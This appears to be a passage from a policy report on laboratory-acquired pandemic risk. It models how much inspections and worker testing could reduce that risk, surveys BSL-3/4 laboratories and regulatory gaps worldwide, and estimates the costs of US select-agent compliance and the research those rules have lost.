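Moderate improvements to several links in the chain can add up to a large one. As an illustration, suppose that better procedures and inspections lead to 30 per cent fewer infections, and that testing halves the number of escapes per infection. The risk that remains is

**0.70 × 0.50 = 0.35, or 35 per cent of the original.**

In this illustration, the two measures together would remove 65 per cent of the risk. The figure for testing is close to what Cohen's model gives for weekly testing under optimistic assumptions. The figure for inspections is a generous guess, since it exceeds the 25 per cent reduction that Schubert's group found for ordinary injuries. The table compares this illustration with two others that take their numbers directly from the studies. All three assume that laboratory infections respond to inspections as factory injuries do, which nobody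 has tested.

| Illustration | Infections remaining | Escapes per infection remaining | Risk remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main example | 70% | 50% | 35% |
| Weak effects: the 4% fall in injuries from the federal lottery, and one pessimistic test a week | 96% | 71% | 68% |
| Strong effects: the pooled 25% fall in injuries, and five optimistic tests a week | 75% | 29% | 22% |

Testing accounts for most of the reduction in all three rows, partly because the testing estimate comes from a simulation, where a programme can run as planned, while the inspection estimate comes from studies of real workplaces. A real testing programme would probably achieve less, because some workers would skip tests and some managers would hesitate to isolate key staff.

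The same percentage cut in risk prevents far more pandemics when the starting risk is high. Cutting the risk to 35 per cent of its current level would lower the 1.3 per cent a year implied by the 1977 pandemic to about 0.46 per cent, and the chance per decade from 12 to 4.5 per cent. If the current risk is instead the lowest estimate, 0.008 per cent a year, the same cut would prevent less than one-hundredth as many pandemics.

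Multiplying the two reductions also assumes that both measures reach every laboratory equally. Laboratories that neglect their procedures may well neglect testing too. If half of the risk comes from laboratories that adopt neither measure, the remaining risk is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.35, or about 68 per cent of the original. Improvements at the other laboratories could not bring it below 50 per cent.

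## How much risk lies outside the rules?

An infection that escapes from a laboratory in one country can start a pandemic in all of them. A national rule therefore lowers the world's risk only as far as this product allows:

**fall in world risk = country's share of world risk × fall in that country's own risk.**

Millett and Snyder-Beattie guessed that the United States accounts for a quarter of the world's risk. If that is right, and better procedures and routine testing cut US risk by 65 per cent, as in the illustration, world risk would fall by about 16 per cent (0.25 × 0.65), assuming nothing changes elsewhere.

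### Where the laboratories are

In the largest recent count, Garbuglia and colleagues list 110 BSL-4 laboratories in 34 countries and 3,515 BSL-3 laboratories in 149. The Government Accountability Office's *Comparing the U.S. and Selected G20 Members* (2026) lists working BSL-4 laboratories in only 19 countries and Taiwan, with four more countries planning or building one. Countries define maximum containment differently, which probably explains part of the gap.

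The most detailed map, King's College London's *Global BioLabs Report 2023*, is older. It also covers "BSL-3+" laboratories, which add precautions to ordinary BSL-3 for riskier work, most often with avian influenza. No international guidance defines those precautions, and little research shows that they are enough.

| Region | BSL-4 in operation | BSL-4 planned or under construction | BSL-3+, all stages |
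|---|---|---|---|
| Europe | 24 | 2 | 21 |
| North America | 12 | 3 | 19 |
| Asia | 9 | 11 | 10 |
| Oceania | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Africa | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| South America | 0 | 1 | 4 |

Between the start of the COVID-19 pandemic and early 2023, nine countries announced 12 new BSL-4 laboratories, and five of those countries had never had one. As these laboratories open, American rules will cover a shrinking share of the work.

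The United States had 28 of the 106 BSL-4 and BSL-3+ laboratories in operation, or 26 per cent, close to the guess of a quarter. But it has 47 per cent of the BSL-3 laboratories in Garbuglia's count. In *Assessing global pandemic risks from emerging infectious diseases*, Tieman, Oliboni and Campos (2025) estimated that the United States accounted for only 11 per cent of the risk, compared with 30 per cent for India and 6 per cent for China. They weighted each country's BSL-4 and BSL-3+ laboratories by floor area and by how many of King's College London's 48 points for biosafety, biosecurity and research oversight the country lacked, then simulated 30 days of spread along travel routes.

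These shares describe early infections, so a country with a large population scores high even if its laboratories rarely have accidents. The weights are also crude. The United States lacks six of the 48 points and India lacks 37, so a square metre of Indian laboratory counts as six times as dangerous as an American one. No accident records support that ratio. If the American share is between 11 and 47 per cent, a 65 per cent cut in American risk would lower world risk by 7 to 31 per cent.

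### What other countries require

Few countries regulate the choice of experiments. Williams and colleagues report that in 2021 only six of the 26 countries with BSL-4 laboratories had regulations for overseeing research with especially dangerous pathogens or other dual-use research, meaning work that could also be misused to do harm. These rules matter for accidents too, because they cover many of the experiments that could make a pathogen more contagious. King's College London looked for comprehensive national legislation, a stricter test, and found it in one of 27 countries. According to Medical Brief's *More than 100 labs studying deadly viruses, mapping project finds* (2023), only Canada has a law that covers such experiments when the government does not fund them.

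Rules on handling pathogens are more common. King's College London gave 21 of the 27 countries a high score for biosafety. The gaps are wider in countries with BSL-3 laboratories but no BSL-4 laboratories. Garbuglia's group reports that 32 of the 34 African countries with a BSL-3 laboratory lack biosafety regulations, legislation or compulsory training. Less research happens there, so the gap may matter little today, but it will matter more as the number of laboratories grows.

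National scores are a poor guide to how safe a laboratory is, and the two main comparisons contradict each other. King's College London gave Japan 19 out of 20 for biosafety and India five. The Government Accountability Office compared national documents with ten components of American biosafety and biosecurity guidance. It found no matches in Japan's documents covering all pathogens, and at least partial matches for all ten components in India's. King's College London gave points only for legal requirements. The Government Accountability Office also accepted guidance, but left out Japanese rules that apply only to genetically modified organisms. Neither group checked whether countries enforce their rules.

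### Private money and hidden laboratories

Countries with strict rules also have gaps. The American ban on dangerous gain-of-function research covers only federal funding, and according to a footnote in the U.S. Government's policy, stopping all such work requires a new law. An institution with federal life sciences money must look for dangerous projects that other funders support and report them to its main federal funder every year, but it does not have to stop them. The policy encourages but does not require institutions without federal money to set up similar checks, and warns that not doing so may count against them if they later apply for federal funding.

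In 2022 researchers at Boston University made a hybrid of two strains of the COVID-19 virus and tested it in mice. The university's biosafety committee had approved the work, but the NIH learned of it from the news. The university said it had paid for the experiments itself and did not need to tell the agency. The 2026 policy would require a report on such work if the university judged it potentially dangerous, but would not block it. The Risky Research Review Act would not block it either, because its board would rule only on federal funding. Florida's ban covers privately funded work, but only in Florida.

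Private owners hold two of the 66 BSL-4 laboratories whose owners King's College London could identify, and four of the 57 BSL-3+ laboratories. Nobody has estimated the private share of the risk. It could be higher than the 3 to 7 per cent of laboratories in those counts, because companies also work at lower containment levels, and vaccine manufacturers grow far more virus than researchers do, as Merial did at Pirbright.

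Some laboratories are unknown to any regulator. In December 2022 a local code inspector in Reedley, California, noticed a garden hose running into a supposedly empty warehouse. When officials searched it in 2023, they found sick and dead laboratory mice, blood and tissue samples, vials labelled as the COVID-19 virus and HIV, and a freezer labelled "Ebola". Prestige Biotech ran the site without a licence. Honeyman, Moa and colleagues write in *From Reedley to Las Vegas* that the authorities destroyed the samples without testing them, so nobody knows what the vials held. The clean-up cost local government $350,000, according to Rep. Costa's office.

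Federal prosecutors charged the man accused of running the site with lying to regulators and selling misbranded medical devices, among other offences. None of the charges was for simply possessing pathogens. In early 2026 police and the FBI searched a Las Vegas house owned by a company linked to him and found refrigerated vials and laboratory equipment in the garage. His lawyer told the Associated Press (2026) that his client had no part in any laboratory there and had been in custody for three years.

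A cleaner who had entered the garage in April 2025 fell ill five days later. Honeyman and colleagues take the delay as a sign of infection, but nobody has published a diagnosis, and people often fall ill for unrelated reasons. They also cite an estimate, drawn from shipping records, that more than 500 similar laboratories may exist in the United States. It is hard to tell from equipment orders what a laboratory holds, so the estimate is at best a guess at how many there are.

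These sites probably add less to pandemic risk than their discovery suggests. The COVID-19 virus and HIV already circulate, so a leak of either would cause illness but not a new pandemic. An amateur laboratory would be far more dangerous if it held an extinct influenza strain. The main weakness is detection, because registration and audits work only on laboratories that the authorities know about. *Two Illegal Biolabs Reveal Gaps in U.S. Biosecurity* (Howell, 2026) recommends better oversight of biological research in general. A Canadian-style licence requirement would make it an offence to hold the pathogens without permission, so officials could act without first finding a fraud, but it would not have led anyone to the warehouse sooner.

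### What international bodies can enforce

No international body sets binding standards for laboratories or inspects them.

| Instrument | What it provides | What happens if a country ignores it |
|---|---|---|
| WHO manuals and guidance | Advice on safe and secure laboratories | Nothing |
| World Health Assembly resolution, 2024 | A call for stronger management of laboratory risks | Nothing, because it is not binding |
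| International Health Regulations | A binding duty to report health emergencies and build the capacity to handle them | No penalties, and outside evaluation is voluntary |
| Biological Weapons Convention | A ban on biological weapons, and yearly declarations that include BSL-4 laboratories | No inspectors to check |
| Group of biosafety regulators | Exchange of practice among 11 countries | Nothing |
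| Terms of US grants | Money for laboratories that meet American standards | Loss of the money |

The WHO updated its guidance on laboratory security in 2024. It recommends a biosafety committee in each institution, with national oversight, and advises countries to match precautions to risk, in line with the resolution of the same year (The Microbiologist describes both). The guidance may help governments writing their first rules, but it puts no pressure on those that don't want any. The United States, which has more of these laboratories than any other country, gave notice in January 2025 that it would leave the WHO.

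The declarations that countries submit under the Biological Weapons Convention are the closest thing to an international register of laboratories, but they omit BSL-3+ laboratories, where much of the most disputed influenza research takes place. Of the 27 countries that King's College London examined, nine published their declarations, 16 submitted them privately and two submitted none.

American grant rules carry the strongest sanction, but it works only on laboratories that want the money. The 2026 policy bars federal funding for life sciences research in countries of concern. In other foreign countries, the funding agency must use its own risk assessment to make sure that the institution meets American standards. A laboratory that loses its grant can continue its work with local money, free of the American conditions. The bar may therefore reduce the risk that American taxpayers fund by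 more than it reduces the risk they face.

Garbuglia's group wants an independent international body to audit laboratories, and King's College London recommends that existing networks help set up audits against the ISO 35001 standard. Both proposals would require governments to let foreign auditors into sensitive sites. Such audits are most likely to begin among countries that already have strong rules, where they would achieve the least.

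### Does risky work move elsewhere?

Displacement means that risky work moves to places or funders that the rules do not cover. Nobody has measured it for pathogen research. The NIH grant that supported bat coronavirus research in Wuhan began in June 2014, four months before the American funding pause that is popularly claimed to have pushed coronavirus experiments there. Researchers had also gone to China because the bats were there.

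Stem cell research offers a better-documented parallel. In 2001 President Bush limited federal funding for research on human embryonic stem cells. Roger Pedersen, a leading researcher in San Francisco, left for Cambridge, England, that year, and in 2004 California's voters approved $3 billion in bonds for the field. However, stem cells promised treatments that patients and investors wanted. Few private funders have the same reason to pay for a more contagious influenza virus, though a foreign government might fund one.

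To see how much displacement could matter, suppose the world's risk is 100 units, 25 of them from American work. One-fifth of the American work, carrying five units of risk, moves to places where the same work is three times as risky. The rest stays and becomes 65 per cent safer.

- Work that was always elsewhere: 75 units
- Work that stays in the United States: 20 × 0.35 = 7 units
- Work that moves: 5 × 3 = 15 units

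The total is 97, so world risk falls by 3 per cent instead of 16. The table varies both assumptions.

| Share of American work that moves | Same risk as before the reform | Three times the risk | Six times the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Falls 16% | Falls 16% | Falls 16% |
| One-tenth | Falls 15% | Falls 10% | Falls 2% |
| One-fifth | Falls 13% | Falls 3% | Rises 12% |
| Three-tenths | Falls 11% | Rises 4% | Rises 26% |

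If the laboratories that take on the work are three times as risky, the reform does more harm than good once about a quarter of the work has moved. If they are six times as risky, it does so once 12 per cent has moved. These multiples are guesses. Tieman's method of counting missing points would rate China's laboratories 2.5 times as risky as American ones and India's six times, but it measures laws rather than accidents.

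How much work would move abroad depends on the rule. Few scientists would probably emigrate to avoid an inspection or a weekly swab. A ban gives them a much stronger reason, because moving may be the only way to continue. It also displaces the most dangerous work, so one-fifth of the projects could carry far more than one-fifth of the risk. Displacement is therefore a more serious objection to bans than to safety rules. But a researcher who leaves needs a new funder, a suitable laboratory and permission to work with the pathogen, and some would change subject instead.

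### Rules can spread too

National rules can also lower the risk abroad. In 1969 the American safety specialist Arnold Wedum proposed sorting pathogens into four levels of risk. According to Garbuglia and colleagues, the US health agencies and the WHO later accepted the scheme, and today's four risk groups come from it. Many countries now use containment levels similar to the American ones. Countries that pay for laboratories abroad can also pass on their standards. The United States had the chance to do this in Kazakhstan, and China had the chance in Sierra Leone.

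Scientists sometimes agree to limits that no law requires. In January 2012, 39 influenza researchers from several countries, including Fouchier and Kawaoka, agreed to stop experiments on making H5N1 spread between mammals. When the pause ended a year later, they asked colleagues with American funding, wherever they worked, to wait until the US government had finished its rules. Those with other funders could restart once their own governments agreed. The voluntary pause covered researchers in several countries, but within a year the conditions for restarting differed by funder and country.

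Even limited imitation by other countries would reduce world risk substantially, because most of the risk is probably outside the United States. If American reforms led other countries to cut their own risk by only 10 per cent, world risk would fall by about 24 per cent instead of 16. In the example where one-fifth of the work moves, a 15 per cent cut everywhere outside the United States would offset the whole loss.

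Whether other countries would follow the United States is uncertain. Risk groups and containment levels spread over decades, with the WHO's help, and they governed how laboratories worked without requiring them to give up research. The American rules on dangerous experiments have changed four times since 2014, which makes them hard to copy. Other governments may also see a chance to lead in a field that the United States has left.

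## What do licensing, auditing and compliance cost?

Whether other governments copy American rules will depend partly on what they cost. Taxpayers pay for the regulator, and that cost is easy to look up. In the 2016 budget year, the two agencies that run the Federal Select Agent Program had about $26.5 million for it, or $96,000 for each registered institution. Laboratories pay for alarms, staff vetting, training and paperwork. Most of that spending is not listed separately in their budgets, so estimates of it come from interviews, surveys and rough calculations.

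### What regulators spend

In 2016, CDC had about $21 million to oversee 238 institutions, and the Department of Agriculture had about $5.5 million to oversee the other 38, according to a 2017 report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO). That is about $88,000 per institution at CDC and $145,000 at the department. GAO calls the program fragmented, and two offices with separate inspectors and records probably cost more than one. But the per-institution figures are hard to compare, because the institutions differ and a single registration can cover several laboratories.

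These budgets leave out the FBI's background checks on staff. Updating them with the budget of the CDC division that runs the agency's part of the program would be misleading, because that division also issues permits for importing infectious material (CDC, 2026).

By 2024 the number of registered institutions had fallen from 276 to 230. According to the Federal Select Agent Program, CDC oversaw 84 per cent of them, or about 193, so nearly all of the drop was among institutions overseen by CDC. American prices rose by about 31 per cent between 2016 and 2024. If the program's budget kept pace, it reached $35 million, or $150,000 per institution. If the budget did not grow, it came to $115,000 per institution.

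These averages overstate the cost of an extra inspection, because much of the budget pays for other work, such as approving changes to registrations. One proxy is the £174 an hour that Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) charged employers for its inspectors' time in 2024–25 when it found a serious breach at an ordinary workplace. If four inspectors each spent two weeks preparing for a visit, making it and writing it up, their 320 hours would cost about £56,000, or $71,000, at that rate. A second round of the program's 196 yearly visits would then cost about $14 million. The Gujarat experiment with extra inspections is a reason to spend that money on better-targeted visits instead.

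Select-agent rules cover only a small part of pathogen research. Garbuglia and colleagues' count implies that the United States has about 1,650 BSL-3 laboratories. Overseeing all of them as closely as registered institutions are overseen now would cost about $250 million a year. This estimate is probably too high, because many of the laboratories belong to the same institutions and some are already in the select-agent program.

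Dividing the British or Canadian regulator's budget by the number of laboratories would not show what it costs to oversee them. Britain's HSE covers every kind of workplace, from farms to building sites, and the Public Health Agency of Canada also pays for disease surveillance and vaccination programmes.

Britain also exempts employers who deliberately work with certain biological agents from the hourly charge, though they pay fees when they notify the HSE of some genetic modification work. Taxpayers therefore pay much of the cost of inspection there. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission recovers most of its budget from the companies it licenses. A select agent program funded that way would have to charge each institution an average of $115,000 to $150,000 a year, and some laboratories have already left the program over smaller expenses.

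### The price of a review board

The Congressional Budget Office estimated that carrying out the Risky Research Review Act, including its permanent review board, would cost $293 million over a decade, according to Axios' *Document watch* (2025). That is about $29 million a year, slightly more than the whole select agent program had in 2016. The estimate, dated 20 August 2025, covers the version of the bill that a Senate committee approved that July, according to GovInfo, the government's online archive.

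The bill's staffing limits explain only a small part of the $293 million. The text before the U.S. Congress allows the board an executive director and up to 25 other staff, who would cost $6.5 million a year at a generous $250,000 each. According to PolicySoup's *Risky Research Review Act*, the House version authorises $30 million a year, which comes to $300 million over ten years. The budget office therefore probably assumed that Congress would provide roughly the authorised amount, without pricing each of the board's tasks. If so, the $293 million is a spending limit more than a forecast of what the work would cost.

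Applicants and funding agencies would do much of the work. Every applicant for federal life sciences money would have to declare, under penalty of perjury, whether the research was high-risk. The funding agency would have to check each declaration, keep records for audits and notify the board at least 30 days before making an award. Each agency would also have to assign at least one full-time employee to help the board. An estimate of federal spending leaves out the hours universities put in.

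Each decision would cost over $700,000 if the board ruled on 40 projects a year, the number that the NIH suspended under the 2025 order, and about $73,000 if it ruled on 400. Both figures overstate the cost of a review, because the board would also spend money looking for risky projects that applicants had declared safe.

### What registration costs a laboratory

*Historical Case Studies for the Opportunity Cost Analysis*, by Berger, DiEuliis and colleagues, is the most detailed account of laboratories' own costs. They interviewed researchers, safety staff, public health and veterinary laboratories, and companies about two sets of American rules, on select agents and on research that others could misuse. Berger worked at Gryphon Scientific, the firm that had assessed the risks of gain-of-function research. The interviews covered too few institutions to produce averages, and the team presents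 the findings as examples of the kinds of cost that occur.

Many of the costs come from security rules, which aim to stop theft and sabotage more than accidents. In 2012 the program classified the select agents most open to misuse as "Tier 1" and tightened the rules for them. Laboratories holding them had to put three physical barriers around stored material instead of two, install intruder alarms, and arrange for guards or police to arrive within 15 minutes of a break-in. At the end of 2016, about half of the registered institutions had approval to work with Tier 1 agents.

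The cost of these changes depended on what a laboratory already had. Institutions funded by the Defense Department had met similar requirements before 2012, so they paid little or nothing more. One university found the alarm system expensive. Veterinary diagnostic laboratories, whose buildings were about 40 years old on average, faced major renovation. An average cost would hide most of this variation, and a survey of only well-funded research centres would underestimate the cost of the rules.

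Berger and colleagues also report that maintaining security systems costs about as much as buying and installing them, but they don't specify over how many years. A laboratory that spends $200,000 buying and installing alarms and locks would therefore need to budget roughly $400,000 in total. Official estimates that count only the initial spending would leave out half the total.

#### Vetting staff

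For Tier 1 agents, institutions must assess each person's suitability as well as the FBI check, and keep watching for worrying behaviour. Some institutions add a yearly review by a psychiatrist. The checks and assessments can cost more than $2,000 a person.

The average registered institution had 39 people with access in 2024. If all of them worked with Tier 1 agents, one round of vetting at $2,000 each would cost about $77,000. Most institutions would spend less because many staff do not work with Tier 1 agents, and some universities have rearranged their laboratories so that fewer people need access. Public health and veterinary laboratories often cannot do this because their staff share rooms and test for many pathogens, so they would have to vet nearly everyone. Several gave up their Tier 1 status or their whole registration instead.

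Waiting can cost more than the vetting. The FBI check takes one to a few months for an American and can take much longer for a foreigner. Until the check clears, a registered colleague has to escort the new employee at all times in areas with access to select agents. If a new researcher costs $100,000 a year in pay and benefits, three months of waiting costs up to $25,000, more than ten times the price of the vetting. The actual loss is smaller because new staff can spend some of the time training in a BSL-2 laboratory. Some laboratories have stopped hiring foreigners to avoid paying salaries during the wait.

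Little of this spending makes a laboratory-caused pandemic less likely, because measures such as burglar alarms don't detect infected workers. Tier 1 rules also require health monitoring for people with access, which could catch an infection, but the interviews include no separate cost for it. An estimate of the cost of accident prevention should exclude security, but the available figures rarely separate the two.

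#### Proving that a pathogen is dead

One select-agent rule directly addresses incomplete inactivation, the mistake most strongly linked to outbreaks. Since 2017, a registered laboratory that inactivates a select agent for later use has had to use a method it has validated itself and confirm with a test that nothing survived. The program introduced the rule after the Defense Department's live anthrax shipments came to light.

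The rule did not explicitly require laboratories to repeat their validation experiments, but Berger's group found that they had to in practice, because inspectors may ask for the data and many laboratories had none of their own. Repeating the experiments took staff time and materials. The program's guidance also set no fixed standard beyond keeping the risk of live agent remaining "as low as realistically possible", so biosafety committees had to ask the program what that meant. A clear numerical standard and a few approved methods for common pathogens would cut the cost without weakening the protection.

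#### Why official estimates fall short

American agencies publish a cost analysis when they change the select agent rules. The Agriculture Department's 2012 rule, published in the Federal Register as *Agricultural Bioterrorism Protection Act of 2002* (2012), lists diagnostic and research laboratories, universities, government bodies and private companies among those affected. The 2017 rule from HHS, the health department, treats registration as a duty that laboratories already had. These analyses are a poor guide to the cost of the whole system because they estimate only the cost of changing the rules.

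A survey of today's 230 registered institutions would also understate what registration would cost a typical new laboratory, because it would reach only those that could afford to stay in the program. Many institutions let their registrations lapse after the program tightened its rules in 2005, and some that worked with Tier 1 agents or the SARS virus left after 2012. Berger's group reports that the cost of security was a major reason.

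These costs may have partly caused the fall from 276 institutions to 230, though mergers and changes in research funding could also explain it. Accident risk is lower when fewer laboratories hold the SARS virus, but a rule that works by making research expensive drives out poorly funded laboratories, which are not necessarily the dangerous ones.

### Who ends up paying

Laboratories initially pay most of these costs, but they sometimes pass them on. Small companies that develop vaccines and drugs against select agents usually hire specialist contract laboratories to do the dangerous experiments. Those laboratories add the cost of compliance to their fees, and the government, which funds most of this work, pays the fees. At least one large company closed some of its own laboratories and switched to contractors. If the government's research budget stays the same, the government can fund less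 research.

Universities are less able to pass the cost on. Most pay for vetting from institutional funds rather than individual research grants, and no federal grant covers the upkeep of their security equipment. Public health laboratories get a little federal money for this upkeep, and veterinary laboratories get none. Federal money does support security, directly or indirectly, at government laboratories and the large containment centres that the NIH helped to build.

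An unfunded duty costs a rich research centre a small part of its budget, but it may close a state laboratory that would diagnose the first cases in an outbreak. This difference affects who would resist a new rule and what effect the rule would have. People interviewed by Berger's group suggested dedicated funding for compliance and more money for the regulator, so that inspectors would interpret the rules consistently and answer questions faster. A larger regulatory budget could save laboratories more than it costs taxpayers, but nobody has measured whether it would.

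Laboratories would bear some containment costs even without a regulator. The National Bio and Agro-Defense Facility in Kansas, the animal-disease laboratory whose planning documents Klotz and Sylvester used, cost about $1.25 billion to build. If running it takes only 5 per cent of that a year, the annual cost is over $60 million, about 400 times what the regulator spends on an average registered institution. Most of that money pays for a building that can hold foot-and-mouth virus safely, which any responsible owner would want, so only features that exist purely because of a rule are a cost of regulation.

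A few such features may be unnecessary. The machinery that controls air pressure in BSL-4 laboratories, for example, is complex and expensive. Calculations published in 2022 suggest that in airtight suites, pressure differences between the inner rooms add no safety. That conclusion does not apply to BSL-3 laboratories, which are usually not airtight, and official guidance has not changed. But testing whether expensive requirements work would be a cheap way to lower costs and might free money for better precautions.

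### Reviews, declarations and audits

The main burden of rules on risky experiments is time. Berger's group points out that this burden depends on how many proposals a university has to screen, since someone must examine each one to find the few that the rules cover. Even documenting an exemption takes work.

Suppose researchers submit 10,000 proposals, each needing two hours of staff time to classify and check, and 50 need a full 80-hour assessment. At $100 an hour, the classification costs $2 million and the assessments cost $400,000. A clearer definition of dangerous research would therefore save more money than a faster review of difficult cases. Under the 2026 policy, a simple exemption for work that involves no pathogens or toxins could remove most of the screening.

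In 2022 the Council on Governmental Relations, an association of American research universities, surveyed its members on the cost of new federal requirements for researchers to disclose their outside funding and foreign ties. The average first-year cost was over $100,000 at smaller institutions and over $400,000 at medium and large ones. The council expected the total to exceed $50 million, and a large part of it to recur each year. These figures are only a proxy for the cost of the 2026 policy, which also requires declarations, training and a responsible official, but affects mainly life scientists. The universities that supplied the estimates also had an interest in showing that the rules were expensive.

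The NIH draft on biosafety would raise some costs and lower others. Its wider scope would give biosafety committees more projects to oversee. But it would let research approved by another federal agency proceed under that agency's oversight, which should spare some laboratories a duplicate review, and its lighter treatment of low-risk projects would save committee time. A committee of five members who each spend four hours a month on its work uses 240 hours a year, worth about $24,000 at $100 an hour. The salary of the safety officer who prepares the cases is probably several times as much.

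Random audits of declarations would be cheap by comparison. If one check takes four hours, auditing 2,500 of the 10,000 proposals would cost $1 million. Checking only the 500 that involve pathogens would cost $200,000.

Auditing a laboratory in person costs more. As a guess, an outside auditor might spend five days on an ISO 35001 audit at $2,000 a day, and laboratory staff might spend 160 hours preparing, at $50 an hour. Repeating one audit in five to check the auditors, as in Gujarat, would add an average of $2,000, for a total of $20,000 per laboratory. In Gujarat the cheap audits were the dishonest ones, so a very low quote is a warning sign.

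### The cost of testing workers

Routine testing of laboratory workers is easier to price than most measures because its main ingredient has a market price. Suppose a laboratory tests 20 workers twice a week for 50 weeks:

**20 × 2 × 50 = 2,000 tests per laboratory-year.**

Medicare, the US public health insurer for older people, has paid about $51 for a standard laboratory test for the COVID-19 virus and about $143 for one that also detects influenza and RSV, another common virus. A large laboratory can charge much less when it handles many samples. The Broad Institute, a research centre in Massachusetts, tested college students and staff in 2020 for about $25 a test. The 2,000 tests would cost $50,000 at the lowest price, $103,000 at the middle one and $285,000 at the highest. Each swab takes perhaps five minutes of a worker's time, which adds about $8,000 a year at $50 an hour.

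#### Two false alarms a year

A test's specificity is the share of uninfected people who correctly get a negative result. At a specificity of 99.9 per cent, one test in 1,000 gives a false alarm, so the laboratory should expect

**2,000 × 0.001 = 2 false alarms a year.**

The chance of at least one in a year is 86 per cent. At 99.5 per cent the laboratory would have ten a year.

Almost every alarm of this kind would be false. A laboratory would have about 800 false alarms for each real infection at the infection rate from select-agent records (0.25 per 100 laboratory-years), and about 70 at the rate from the NIH reports (2.8 per 100). Staff might stop taking positive results seriously, and a slow response to a real infection would waste the whole programme.

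A prompt second test solves most of this problem. If errors in the two tests are independent, both would be wrong for an uninfected person only once in a million, or once every 500 laboratory-years. But some errors are not independent. During the COVID-19 pandemic, researchers in the Boston area reported that uninfected laboratory workers had tested positive because harmless DNA used in their experiments contained the genetic sequence that the test detects. The second test should therefore look for a different part of the virus, one that the laboratory's own materials lack.

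The cost of a false alarm depends on what the laboratory does while it waits for the second test result. Suppose the worker stays home for two days at $400 a day and a rushed second test costs $200. The other 19 workers switch to daily tests for those two days, as in Cohen's model, which adds about $1,950 at $51 a test. The total is roughly $3,000 per false alarm, or $6,000 a year. If the whole laboratory stops work for two days, each false alarm costs about $18,000.

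| Price per test | Tests | Swabbing time | Two false alarms | Total per laboratory-year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $25 | $50,000 | $8,000 | $4,000 | $62,000 |
| $51 | $103,000 | $8,000 | $6,000 | $117,000 |
| $143 | $285,000 | $8,000 | $13,000 | $306,000 |

The table leaves out a half-time coordinator, who might cost another $50,000 a year. It also leaves out real infections that workers catch outside the laboratory. About 8 per cent of Americans fall ill with influenza in an average season, so 20 workers would have one or two cases a year, plus some cases of COVID-19. The laboratory would have to analyse the virus from each case to check that it was not the laboratory's own strain. In winter these cases could easily outnumber the false alarms.

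#### Cheaper ways to test

Combining samples would make testing much cheaper. If the laboratory tests swabs from five workers as one mixture, it needs 400 tests a year instead of 2,000, plus a few individual tests whenever a mixture is positive. At $51 each, the 400 tests would cost about $20,000, and the expected number of false alarms from them would be 0.4 a year instead of two. Mixing dilutes each sample, so the test may miss some early infections. But in Cohen's simulations, frequent testing generally did more good than a slightly more sensitive test, so combining samples is probably worthwhile.

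Testing once a week instead of twice would halve the cost of the individual tests, saving $51,000 a year at $51 a test. In Cohen's simulations, most of the protection comes from the first weekly test.

In the United States, a laboratory that reports individual test results for people's health care must have federal certification for clinical testing. Most research laboratories lack it, so even one with the right machines usually can't run such tests itself for the price of the chemicals. A nearby university hospital may be able to run them, but a laboratory working with a rare or altered virus might need a test that no hospital offers.

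The national cost of testing depends on who takes part. At $117,000 per institution, it would be $1.6 million a year for the 14 influenza institutions on Klotz's list and $12 million for the roughly 100 American influenza and coronavirus laboratories in Gryphon's draft. Testing everyone with access to select agents would take about 890,000 tests and cost $46 million for the tests alone. Much of that would be wasted on people who handle toxins or bacteria that rarely spread between people.

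### The figures side by side

The amounts in the table measure different things, so they cannot be added together to get the cost of a single system. Taxpayers fund the regulator's budget, while laboratories initially pay for vetting, audits and testing. The total column is empty where nobody has a reliable count of the facilities.

| Measure | Total cost | Cost per facility | Kind of number |
|---|---|---|---|
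| CDC's part of the select agent program, 2016 | $21 million a year | $88,000 | Budget |
| Agriculture Department's part, 2016 | $5.5 million a year | $145,000 | Budget |
| Both parts, in 2024 prices | $35 million a year | $150,000 | Proxy: 2016 budgets adjusted for inflation |
| Review board in the Risky Research Review Act | $29 million a year | $12,000, if shared among about 2,500 institutions with NIH money | Official estimate, divided by a rough count |
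| Vetting 39 people for Tier 1 access | – | $77,000 a round | Proxy: interview figure times average staff |
| Federal disclosure rules | Over $50 million in the first year | Over $100,000 to over $400,000 | Survey of universities, a proxy for the 2026 policy |
| Outside audit to ISO 35001 | – | $20,000 an audit | Guess |
| Testing 20 workers twice a week | – | $62,000–306,000 a year | Calculation from test prices and guesses about staff time |

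Several rows show a cost of around $100,000 per facility. The methods have nothing in common, so the agreement is a coincidence, but the figure is still useful for scale. A registered institution with 39 people on $100,000 a year spends $3.9 million on staff, so a new duty costing $100,000 adds about 2.6 per cent to that. For a state laboratory with a handful of people who test for dangerous pathogens a few times a year, $100,000 could pay for a whole post.

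## What research is lost or delayed?

When a laboratory drops a study because of the rules, it saves money, so its accounts don't include the loss to people who would have benefited from the results. That loss is hard to measure because nobody records the experiments researchers decide not to propose. The best evidence is one statistical study, some interviews, and counts of projects the US government has suspended.

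### Anthrax and Ebola research after 2001

In 2001 and 2002 Congress passed the two laws that restrict who may hold select agents and require laboratories to register. Beatrice Dias and three colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University compared research on anthrax bacteria and Ebola virus before and after these laws, and published the results in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2010. For comparison they used *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a common cause of hospital infections that the laws don't cover. They divided the number of research papers by the federal money awarded. Morse (2015), in *Pathogen Security*, gives the averages:

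| Pathogen | Papers per $1 million before 2002 | Papers per $1 million after 2002 | Rise in cost per paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthrax bacteria | 17 | 3 | 5.7-fold |
| Ebola virus | 14 | 6 | 2.3-fold |
| *Klebsiella* (not regulated) | 26 | 17 | 1.5-fold |

The cost of a *Klebsiella* paper also rose, so something besides the laws was making research more expensive. Adjusted for that rise, the cost per paper increased 3.7-fold for anthrax and 1.5-fold for Ebola. If the laws caused all of the remaining increase, each million dollars produced three anthrax papers instead of about 11, and six Ebola papers instead of about nine.

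The laws' true effect is probably smaller. Morse points out that the study didn't account for the kind of research the money paid for, or for the rising price of laboratory animals and animal experiments at BSL-3 and BSL-4. Funding also surged after the anthrax letters. New money often goes first to equipment and training, and papers follow years later. Morse worked for the CDC and co-chaired the committee behind the first version of the rules, so he had a reason to look for other explanations, but these are sound.

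Several predicted harms did not appear. The yearly number of papers on both pathogens rose because funding grew faster than costs. According to CMU Portugal's *Carnegie Mellon Researchers Show that the USA PATRIOT Act and the Bioterrorism* (2010), there was no mass exodus of American scientists, and the US Army collaborated more than before. New scientists entered the field, though many soon left.

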